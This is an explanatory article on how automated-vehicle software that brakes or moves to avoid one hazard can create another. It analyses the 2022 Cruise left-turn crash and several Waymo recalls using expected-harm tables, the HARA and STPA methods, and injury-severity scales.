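# How learned systems avoid one rare hazard by causing another

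## How avoiding one danger can cause a worse one

Automated vehicles, robots and drones use software that detects danger and acts to avoid it, usually by braking, steering away or stopping. Sometimes this action creates a new danger. For example, a car that brakes to avoid one vehicle may stop in the path of another. The danger the system detects or predicts is the original hazard, and the danger its action creates is the induced hazard. Avoidance does more harm than good when the induced hazard outweighs the original one, which can easily happen if nobody has compared them.

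One example is a crash in San Francisco on June 3, 2022. A driverless taxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, was heading east on Geary Boulevard and began a left turn onto Spruce Street. It had a green light, but no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic. A Toyota Prius was approaching from the other direction at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in the far right lane, which was for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed to notify the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, of a safety defect, the taxi's software predicted that the Prius would turn right, directly into the taxi's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the taxi stopped partway through its turn. The Prius then left the turn lane, went straight and struck the taxi's right rear side.

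The Drive (2022) learned from the police that the taxi had three passengers and the Prius had two occupants. People in both cars received treatment for minor injuries, according to the California DMV's *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022). In the recall report, Cruise defended the braking, writing that its system faced "two different risk scenarios" and picked the one that then seemed less likely to end in a serious crash. Judging that defense requires a rough understanding of how such software determines a car's movements.

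### From sensors to a movement

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Its perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the surroundings, such as a Prius in the right-hand lane doing 40 mph. Its prediction software estimates where each road user will go next, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The planner then chooses the car's next movement.

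A planner chooses between actions using its objective, a measure of better and worse that developers build or train it to maximize or minimize. In a hand-written planner, the objective is typically a weighted sum of penalties for things such as passing close to another car, braking hard and causing delay. The engineers pick the weights and can look them up later.

In reinforcement learning, the software drives, usually in simulation, while a reward function scores each step. Training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent and produces a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the company's robotaxi software this way, with rewards and penalties inside a simulator. A policy need not contain a list of collisions and their penalties. If a reward function deducted 100 points for a front-end crash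 and nothing for being hit while stopped across a live traffic lane, training would tend to produce a car that stops across live lanes, and engineers could not trace that behavior to a particular line of code.

Some developers add a separate check on what the learned part proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a layer that tests every proposed path against traffic law and hard constraints, which are limits the car may not exceed whatever the benefit. The layer acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. A check like this is most useful when at least one path is clear. If Cruise's account is right, the taxi on Geary Boulevard had no such path among those it was considering. A rule against risking a collision gives no basis for choosing between two paths that both risk one, so the system also needs a way to compare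 them.

### Comparing the harm of acting and of not acting

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, as distinct from how likely it is. Expected harm combines the two:

expected harm of an action = Σ (probability of each harm, given that action × severity of that harm)

A system should take an avoiding action only if the expected harm of doing so is lower than the expected harm of continuing its current movement. For the taxi, continuing meant completing the turn.

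The figures in the following table are fictional, since Cruise published none. On their severity scale, a front-end collision counts 100 and a hit on the taxi's side 30. A slow collision with a taxi that has already braked counts 40, because it would still come from the front.

| | The Prius turns right | The Prius goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxi completes the turn** | 50% chance of a front-end collision: 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 10% chance of a side collision: 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
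| **Taxi brakes and stops** | 5% chance of a slow frontal collision: 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 60% chance of a side collision: 0.6 × 30 = 18 |

The 18 in the bottom right corner is mostly induced hazard, because a stopped taxi is still in the lane when the Prius arrives. If the taxi had kept moving, it would usually have cleared the lane by then.

If the chance of a right turn is 80 percent, completing the turn has an expected harm of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 3 = 40.6, and braking has 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.2, so braking is much better. At a 20 percent chance, the totals are 12.4 for completing the turn and 14.8 for braking, so the taxi should keep going. The two are equal at about 24 percent, which is the action threshold for this table.

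Real objectives also include delay, comfort and traffic law, and a real planner chooses again many times as the scene changes. So once the Prius had left its lane, standing still was one option to compare with others, such as rolling forward out of the way if there was time.

### Four faults that end in the same crash

The taxi may have braked because its software overestimated the chance that the Prius would turn right. If the software put that chance at 80 percent when the evidence supported only 15, the taxi chose the more dangerous action, because at 15 percent braking has an expected harm of 15.6, compared with about 10 for completing the turn. The Prius's speed gives some reason to suspect such an error, since few drivers take a city corner at 40 mph. But Cruise argued that the car's position in a right-turn lane reasonably indicated a right turn, and the Prius may still have had room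 to slow down. The filing does not give the distance between the cars.

A wrong severity value could have had the same effect even with a perfect forecast of the Prius. If the true chance of a right turn is 20 percent, completing the turn is slightly safer. But if the objective counts a side collision as 10 instead of 30, the totals become 10.8 for completing the turn and 5.2 for braking, so the taxi brakes.

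The software may also have left the induced hazard out of its comparison. Without the 18 in the table, braking is the better choice at every probability, even when the Prius is certain to go straight. Emergency features are prone to this omission because their developers design them around the one collision they should prevent. Cruise described the reflexive planner's braking only in terms of avoiding a severe front-end collision. The company's phrase about two risk scenarios suggests that the software weighed the alternative, but the phrase could equally be the engineers' reconstruction of the event afterward.

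The comparison may also have been right and the result bad luck. If 80 percent was the correct figure, braking was clearly the safer choice, but the Prius would still go straight in 20 percent of such cases and hit the taxi in 60 percent of those. That is 12 such crashes for every 100 correct decisions. Cruise gave essentially this account of June 3. It also cited the police finding that the Prius was the "party at most fault", but fault in traffic law doesn't determine whether the taxi chose the safer option.

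These faults need different repairs. If the forecast was bad, developers need to improve the predictions, and if a severity was wrong, they need to change the objective. If a hazard was missing, someone has to think of it before anyone can give it a weight. If the outcome was bad luck, the decision needs no change, and changing it could do harm. On the figures above, a developer who taught the taxi never to brake in such a turn would raise its expected harm from 5.2 to 40.6 in the 80 percent case.

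### Why the crash does not reveal the fault

All four cases look the same, with a taxi stopped in the intersection and a Prius in its side, but people tend to judge a decision by its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and monetary gambles to subjects and told them how each had turned out. The subjects understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the outcome should have made no difference, but they rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, each of whom saw the same decision with different outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people, without showing anyone both outcomes, and found the same bias, even though participants said outcomes shouldn't affect their judgment.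 The bias also works in the other direction, since a taxi that brakes for a bad reason but isn't hit leaves no crash to investigate.

The official record of the Cruise case also leaves the question open. NHTSA said the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path or be insufficiently reactive" to a sudden change of path (quoted in Claims Journal, 2022). The first fault is a wrong probability, while the second concerns what the taxi did after the Prius changed course. Cruise's filing contains a similar admission a few lines below its claim that the system chose the lesser risk. The claim and the admission are compatible, since a system can choose correctly based on a poor forecast, but they would lead an engineer to look for the problem in different places.

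Cruise said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that it had agreed to a recall in deference to NHTSA, which had suggested a recall notice as the appropriate way to inform the public. The recall therefore doesn't show that Cruise accepted that the decision was wrong. The company counted only one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns.

Cruise's remedy is better evidence, and it suggests that prediction was the weak part. The company first disabled unprotected left turns and shrank the area in which its cars operated. On July 6 it released software with better prediction, which it said would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. This evidence is not conclusive, because the release also changed other things, and because a better forecaster would do better in this scene whether or not the old forecast was reasonable given the information it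 used. CNN's *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* (2022) reports that a Cruise spokeswoman would not say what the car could have done differently, and that the company would not release video.

To tell the faults apart, an investigator would need the probabilities that the software computed before it braked, the harms it took into account and the weight it gave to each. The investigator would still not know whether the probabilities were accurate. An 80 percent forecast that a car will turn is accurate if about 80 of every 100 cars in that position turn, so it has to be checked against many similar scenes rather than a single one.

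### What recall reports leave out

If an investigator traces a crash to a bad weight or rule, a designer would then want to know whether somebody chose it or training produced it. An engineer can directly correct a number set by hand, but correcting learned behavior means changing the training data or the reward function, training again, and testing whether the new policy behaves badly in some other way.

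Recall reports rarely explain how the fault arose. In the left-turn filing, the field for the cause of the defect reads "NR", for not reported. After one of its cars hit a San Francisco bus in March 2023, Cruise attributed the collision to "an issue related to prediction" of how articulated vehicles move. This identifies the faulty component but doesn't explain what made it faulty. A later recall over unexpected braking has the same gap. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the agency's summary on closing its investigation of Cruise's hard braking, lists "improvements to perception, prediction, and planning" as part of the remedy.

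A component's name does not show whether it is hand-written or learned. Planners, like perception systems, can be learned. Niendorf and Agon reported in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (2021) that a machine-learned planner was the default on their company's cars in that city. Asking a company often reveals little more. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that Waymo's software learns from data how to represent each object on the road, but that Waymo gave few details of how. An outside reader of a recall report can therefore often tell which part failed, but seldom whether the fault came from hand-written code or from training.

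### Countervailing risks

Regulators met the same problem long before driverless cars existed. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, collected cases in which measures against one risk to health or the environment had created others. They called the risk a measure is meant to reduce the "target risk" and the risk it creates the "countervailing risk". These correspond to the original and induced hazards. Airbags became a standard example. According to government figures cited by Wiener (1998) in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, while driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Wiener argues that the reduction in the target risk should exceed the added countervailing risk by as much as possible, while the cost of the analysis is kept down, which amounts to the expected-harm comparison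 applied to a whole policy. He rejects both "do no harm", which would rule out airbags altogether, and ignoring side effects.

Graham and Wiener also sorted countervailing risks by the type of harm and who bears it. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of their book, describes a "risk transfer" as moving the same type of harm onto different people, and a "risk transformation" as bringing a different harm to different people. The Cruise taxi exposed the same two sets of occupants to another collision. If it had stopped in front of a motorcyclist following close behind, it would have transferred the risk to someone with no part in the original conflict. Graham and Wiener argued that regulators tend to overlook such people because they fall outside the regulator's remit and have no voice in the decision. A braking feature that accounts only for the vehicle ahead similarly leaves out anyone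 following behind.

Esty found their advice to "treat the whole patient" too abstract to be very useful, and it leaves open how far an analyst should look. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, restates it as steps. Decision makers should first work out the consequences of each option, including good side effects, then weigh them against each other, and then look for an option that reduces several risks at once. With airbags, that meant moving children to the back seat and designing bags that adjust to the occupant. For the taxi, it would have meant taking a path that avoided both collisions, which Cruise said its new software would have found. But decision makers can weigh only the dangers that someone has already identified.

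## Listing the dangers that an avoidance rule creates

An induced hazard arises only when the system acts, so a designer starts by listing every action the system can take to avoid something, such as braking, swerving, pulling over or moving out of another vehicle's way. For each action, the designer asks what could happen if the system takes it wrongly, too early, too late or for too long.

The Cruise taxi's hard braking on Geary Boulevard could create danger in four ways. If the taxi wrongly brakes for a Prius that is going straight, it stops in that car's path. If it brakes too early, while still in its own lane, a driver following closely may hit it. If it brakes too late, it may still have the front-end collision and then block the oncoming lanes. If it brakes for too long, it stays in the way after the Prius has changed course, when it might have had time to roll clear. Asking only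 whether the taxi was right to brake would probably reveal just one of these dangers.

Safety engineers have two standard methods for asking such questions systematically, called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). A Waymo recall of December 2025 can illustrate both. The avoiding action in that case was to start moving, which few people would think of as a safety measure.

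### A rule against blocking buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended the stop arm on its side, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, some Waymo robotaxis began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses. Media reports led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17, which it recorded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

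Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted in December. Its software has features to keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then moved off to clear the way. Features meant to prevent obstruction therefore created the hazard of a car driving past a school bus while children were getting on or off.

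The features against obstruction were already in place, but according to Waymo, the behavior appeared only with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the new predictions sometimes led it to classify a car waiting at a school bus as an obstruction. Waymo did not give more detail about the change. The release also arrived near the start of the school year, when cars meet more school buses, so a rise in incidents would not by itself have shown that the software was at fault. Waymo's engineers identified the cause while analyzing that rise.

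### Hazard analysis and risk assessment

HARA is the method in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. The analyst describes one function of the vehicle, lists the ways it can go wrong, and lists the situations in which the vehicle will use it. Pairing a malfunction with a situation gives a hazardous event, such as "the car moves off without need" while "a school bus is unloading". The analyst then rates each event on three scales:

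- Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E0, for a situation that practically never arises, to E4, for one that arises on almost every drive. It measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, whether or not anything goes wrong there.
- Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than nine in ten could.

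A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an integrity level from A to D, which determines how strict the later design work and testing must be. When all three ratings are at least 1, the table is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. The analyst then writes a safety goal for each event that has a level, for example that the car must not pass a school bus whose stop arm is out.

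The following ratings for "move off to stop obstructing a priority vehicle" are invented, since Waymo published none.

| Situation | What goes wrong | Ratings | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public bus is pulling out from its stop | The car moves off and scrapes the bus | S1, E4, C2 | A |
| An ambulance is behind the car at a red light | The car moves into cross traffic | S3, E2, C2 | A |
| A school bus has stopped with its lights flashing | The car passes the bus as a child crosses | S3, E3, C3 | C |

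An analyst who considered only city buses and ambulances would have given the function the lowest level, and the arithmetic would not have revealed the missing row. The ratings also depend on where and when the car drives. For example, exposure to school buses is close to zero in July and much higher in September. The controllability rating is high in the last row because the car has no driver to notice the mistake and brake, so only the child and the bus driver can react.

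ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but no component of these cars malfunctioned in the usual sense; the planner applied its rule as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for some situation. Analysts can use the same kind of table for both kinds of problem if they include "the function works exactly as specified" among the ways a system can go wrong.

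### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as control problems. The method has four steps. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as a child's death, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, what each command acts on, and what information comes back. For a robotaxi, the diagram would include the planner, the brakes and steering, the perception and prediction software, the remote staff who advise the car, and the engineers who release new software.

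The analyst then takes each command and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe. Here they are for the command to move off from a stop:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example near a school bus |
|---|---|
| The system does not give it when it is needed | The car stays put and blocks an ambulance |
| The system gives it when it causes danger | The car moves off toward a child who is crossing |
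| The system gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car moves off before the bus has retracted its stop arm |
| The system ends it too soon or continues it too long | The car halts halfway past the bus, where it hides children from other drivers |

This is close to the designer's questions about wrong, early, late and prolonged action, but it adds failure to act. The recall fits the row on timing best, because the cars stopped correctly but drove on too early, before the stop arm was in.

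In the last step, the analyst works out why the system might give each unsafe command. A car could move off too early because its perception software failed to recognize the flashing lights, because its planner ranked another goal above responding to them, or because another component falsely described the scene, for example by reporting that the car was in someone's way. Waymo's account combines a ranking fault with a questionable description. The planner ranked clearing the way above staying still, and the new prediction method produced the description that triggered this ranking at school buses.

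STPA would have been most useful at that last step. If an analyst had written in 2024 that "the car may leave a school bus early if prediction wrongly indicates an obstruction", anyone changing the prediction method in 2025 would have had a specific scene to test. HARA would have shown how serious the event was, but its table has no place to record how a prediction leads to a movement.

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) argue in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* that engineers typically use the two methods in isolation. They connect the methods with a formal mapping from each unsafe command to the hazards and losses it could cause. They also model how a hazardous state turns into a loss or returns to normal driving, and use the result to generate simulations of evasive maneuvers. A smaller team would get some of the same benefit from a reference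 number linking each row of one table to a row of the other.

### Waymo cars and school buses after the fix

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. On October 30, a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected vehicles received it between November 5 and 17. The corrected software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked the behavior to 12 traffic citations, the last on November 14, and to no collisions.

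The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times students usually get on and off buses. In an email on November 24, NHTSA asked the company whether it would do so and whether it had a software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service in school districts and described its fixes as sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). In a more cautious statement, the company said it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (quoted in Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

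Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, a review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. The incident rate could still have dropped a lot, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release had been widely deployed for only about two months before the fix was complete, while NHTSA's earlier evaluation stayed open for almost a year afterward. Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But citations undercount violations, since the first event that Waymo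 recorded did not lead to one.

At least one later incident had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on January 12. The car sent a prompt to Waymo's remote staff to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

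Re-ranking the planner's priorities could not have prevented this, because a person supplied the wrong description. An STPA diagram that includes remote staff would show the agent's answer as an arrow, and the analyst would have to consider what happens when that answer is wrong. One possible remedy is to let a remote agent tell a car to keep waiting, but require stronger evidence before the car accepts an answer that lets it proceed. This remedy would add another row, for a car that blocks the street while waiting behind a broken-down bus.

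### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's second case began on freeways in April 2026, when one car on April 11 and five more on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area. The company restricted freeway driving again and decided on June 8 to recall all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel.

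NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on June 17, says the cars were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" "and/or" did not recognize the construction zone. This wording leaves open whether the cars had detected that the lane was closed. For the six entries in Phoenix, the filing mentions only a failure to recognize the signs, but it repeats both possible causes for the seven in the Bay Area.

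The filing also doesn't name the "other freeway hazards". In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, interprets the wording to mean that the cars may have been getting around backed-up traffic. His interpretation suggests how an ordinary planner could make the mistake. If an objective penalizes closeness to other vehicles, a coned-off lane may score as the best lane on the road because it has no traffic. The penalty for entering must then be large enough to outweigh that advantage, and the software must detect that the penalty applies.

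In a HARA, the hazardous event would be a car entering a closed lane at speed while people are working there. Severity would be S3, and controllability would be C3 because workers on foot may have their backs to the traffic. If the fleet meets closed lanes often enough for E3, the event again reaches level C. The rating is the same whether the car ignored the cones or never recognized them, so it helps engineers decide how urgent a repair is but not what to repair.

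STPA separates the two explanations. If a car recognizes the closure but its planner ranks another hazard higher, engineers need to change the ranking, and better recognition alone may not change the behavior. If the car does not recognize the closure, a new ranking has no effect, because the planner has no closed lane to rank. In a third scenario, the software may assign a 30 percent probability that the lane is closed, and the planner may discount the danger accordingly. Engineers would then have to decide how much weight to give an uncertain closure.

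Waymo repaired both parts. The amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, dated July 2, describes software that recognizes construction zones better, gives them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may already be inside one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that enters one. The update began on June 16, freeway driving started to resume on June 25, and by June 29 all of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the new software. Repairing both parts was sensible given the uncertainty, but a successful repair would not have shown which part had caused the problem.

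### The entries after June

The cars entered closed lanes again in the fall. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the next recall filing, 26E086, lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. All eleven therefore came more than three months after the June software had reached the fleet. Waymo had also released an update on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as Wilkins (2026) quotes the filing in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

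Sources disagree about the date of the last three entries, which affects how one judges the November update. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates three entries on US Route 101 to November 5, before the update. The filing dates three entries to November 9, after the update, and these may be the same three. November 9 seems more likely, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places the Route 101 entries in the previous week.

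The entries continued in the fall despite the June remedy, but the evidence doesn't establish that they had the same cause as those in May. Wilkins quotes the cause as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits these words to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) but links them to the recall filing. They resemble the recognition half of Waymo's June explanation and do not mention other freeway hazards. Perhaps the new ranking fixed the priority fault and recognition remained weak, or perhaps Waymo described the defect more briefly. The fall incidents involved both the fifth-generation vehicles that the June recall covered and sixth-generation ones.

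California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety." It noted that the entries followed corrective actions taken after May 18. The order also cited a car that appeared to try to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo paused freeway service in its other markets too. To return to California's freeways, it must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo is still working on the remedy.

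In reply, Waymo stressed that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. This is weak evidence about how dangerous each entry is. If one entry in five led to a collision, eleven entries would still pass without one about 9 percent of the time. The company also argues that its cars are involved in far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That may be true of its driving overall, but it is weak evidence of how safely the cars drive in construction zones.

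The reply doesn't apply to the other recall that Waymo filed on the same day, November 19, which followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car stopped correctly and then ended the stop too soon, as in the school bus recall, although Waymo had finished that update by November 6.

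### Conflicts between priority rules

In the school bus recall, and possibly the freeway one, two reasonable rules required opposite movements. Cars should get out of the way of priority vehicles but stay still for a school bus. On a freeway, they should avoid hazards but keep out of closed lanes. Testing each rule alone would not have exposed either conflict, because each rule works well in the scenes its developers had in mind.

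A designer can look for such conflicts by checking whether each pair of rules could apply in the same scene but require different movements. With n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 rules give 435 pairs, which a team can review in a few weeks. The same 30 rules give 4,060 groups of three, which is probably too many to discuss one by one. Many pairs never conflict, and the team can start with rules that require the car to move and rules that require it to stay where it is, since those conflict most directly.

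For each conflict, the team has to decide which rule should prevail in that scene, then treat the decision as a new avoiding action with its own induced hazards. Under Waymo's corrected ranking, a car that has stopped for a school bus should stay there even if an ambulance comes up behind it. That is probably right for a half-minute stop with children in the road, but less obviously right if the bus driver has left the lights on after the last child has gone. On the freeway, a car that gives more priority to avoiding construction zones may brake hard behind a stopped truck instead of escaping safely into the empty closed lane beside it. If police direct traffic through a coned-off lane, the car also has to enter a lane it must normally avoid.

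A fixed ranking cannot handle all of these scenes correctly. The team can add exceptions, which multiply the pairs to check, or it can let the planner compare the expected harm of each movement in the current scene. Comparing harms requires far fewer rules, but it needs usable probability estimates and a common scale for an ambulance patient's delay and a child's risk of injury.

### When to redo the list

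The August 2025 release shows why an annual review would be too slow. It was widely deployed in mid-September, and the first known school bus event came on September 22. Nobody had changed the rule that misfired, so a team that reviewed only changed rules would also have missed the problem. A designer has to revisit the list before every software release, including those that change only how the system perceives or predicts.

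This is practical if each row records which outputs trigger the action. The row for leaving a school bus early would list the prediction that the car is obstructing another vehicle, and the team would recheck the row whenever that prediction changed. They could then replay recorded school bus encounters with the old and new software and look for cars that now move off sooner. Waymo found the fault through monitoring after release and took eight weeks from the first known event to finish the correction, while its cars continued to encounter school buses.

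New surroundings also call for a new review, even if the software stays the same. Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, and closed lanes at freeway speed are a different danger from a coned-off city street. A new city, the start of a school term or a new generation of vehicle also calls for a review. So does any incident, because it may reveal a missing row, and any fix, because it changes what the system does.

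Even a team that did all this would not finish the list. Arab and colleagues define a hazardous state as any state with a nonzero chance of leading to a loss, and they accept that analysts cannot identify all such states in advance. They report that their framework covers 100 percent of hazards and unsafe commands, but that figure can only refer to the ones somebody has written down. A team would readily list an officer directing traffic, but it could more easily overlook an officer who has signaled a car to stop and then disappears behind a passing truck, and there are countless variations of that kind.

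Waymo's flood recall earlier in 2026 is another example. On faster roads, its cars could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A list of dangers that contained only "fails to detect water" would have missed this defect.

Koopman cites the floods, school buses and construction zones as three cases in which further incidents followed a quick fix. He doubts that a company can track every real-world hazard closely enough to rely on temporary restrictions, and he thinks Waymo should have investigated after the first freeway event on April 11. His cases don't show how often quick fixes fail, because one that worked would have attracted little attention, but they do give reason to keep a restriction in place until engineers know the cause. After the April entries, Waymo lifted its restrictions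 once it had improved the handling of closures, and seven cars entered construction lanes on a single day in May.

A designer can estimate how incomplete a list is by comparing it with unexpected maneuvers in the field. If nine of the last ten match an existing row, the main problem is that the team has not acted on what it knows. If only three match, the list is still missing common situations, and the team should keep the system out of the places where the unmatched maneuvers happened until it has analyzed them.

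## Putting different harms on one scale

Even after a designer lists the harms that avoidance can cause, the system has to choose between unlike ones, such as a scraped bus and a delayed ambulance. The expected-harm formula can compare them only if their severities are numbers on the same scale. Engineers take these numbers from a safety standard, trauma medicine, crash statistics or government economics, none of which was designed for a planner.

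### Severity classes and injury codes

The hazard tables in the previous section used the classes S0 to S3 from ISO 26262. Between those two ends, S1 covers light and moderate injuries and S2 covers severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, in the wording that *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives. For a particular type of crash, engineers can attach speeds to the classes. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) does this for a car that runs into the back of a stationary vehicle, counting injuries to belted people in the front seats of the striking car:

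| Class | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| S0 | up to 12 mph |
| S1 | 12 to 17 mph |
| S2 | 17 to 23 mph |
| S3 | above 23 mph |

S2 means the chance of a serious injury is above 10 percent, a threshold reached at about 19 mph in one statistical model. The speeds are cautious because the paper assumes the striking car loses all its speed on impact. If the two cars have the same mass, the striking car loses only about half.

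"Serious" here has the meaning given by the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades single injuries and takes their threat to life into account. Its levels, numbered 1 to 6, are minor, moderate, serious, severe, critical and maximal (NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation, *Injury scoring*). A level 4 injury carries a 7.9 to 10.6 percent risk of death, according to *A Generic Trauma Severity Computer Method Applied to Pedestrian Collisions* (2020). AAAM, which owns the scale, explains in its *AIS FAQ's* that level 6 is not a code for death, and people also die of injuries with lower codes. Crash researchers often record only a victim's worst injury, the maximum AIS (MAIS), and write "MAIS 3+" for an injury that is serious or worse.

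Both scales rank harms by severity, but their numbers can't be used for arithmetic. Four minor injuries do not add up to a severe one, and S3 is not three times as bad as S1. A planner that multiplied class numbers by probabilities would therefore produce a total that looks precise but is meaningless.

### Working a collision through an injury-risk curve

An injury-risk curve avoids this problem by giving the probability of a particular injury, which a planner can multiply and add. Most curves start from the change in a car's speed during the collision, called delta-v. Researchers usually fit a logistic function to crash records:

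probability of injury = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × delta-v))

The constants a and b depend on the injury and on the direction of impact, so a frontal crash and a rear-end crash need different curves. For deaths there is also a simpler curve by Joksch, which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) reproduces. In miles per hour it is:

probability of death ≈ (delta-v / 71)⁴

Suppose a 1,200 kg car traveling at 40 mph hits a stopped 1,800 kg robotaxi head-on. Each car's delta-v is the closing speed multiplied by the other car's share of the total mass. That is 40 × 1,800/3,000 = 24 mph for the small car and 40 × 1,200/3,000 = 16 mph for the taxi. The curve then gives the small car's occupants a 1.3 percent chance of death, five times the 0.26 percent for the taxi's occupants, though the taxi is only 50 percent heavier.

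Because of the fourth power, both risks fall to a sixteenth if the driver of the small car can brake to 20 mph before the impact. An avoiding action that gives other drivers time to slow down can therefore prevent most of the expected deaths, even if the cars still collide. Crashes with very different risks can also fall in the same severity class. The curve gives a 1.1 percent chance of death at a delta-v of 23 mph and 51 percent at 60 mph, yet an analyst could reasonably put both crashes in S3.

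This curve leaves out nonfatal injuries, and crash records contain few examples at the extremes. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) points out that, above 85 km/h, a published curve for injuries of any severity fits poorly with the curves for worse injuries. The any-injury curve drops below them, which is impossible because everyone with a serious injury has an injury. The paper uses that curve only up to 85 km/h. A planner that used it without checking its valid range would underestimate the harm in the fastest crashes.

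Developers can use a severity curve in a reward function as well as in a hand-written planner. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) used the Joksch curve as one of its measures of crash severity and described its method as a framework in which others could use a different measure.

### Money values

A designer needs a common unit to compare a death with a broken bumper or a late arrival, and regulators use money. The value of a statistical life is what people would pay in total for many small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, removing a 1 in 100,000 chance of death is worth $142.

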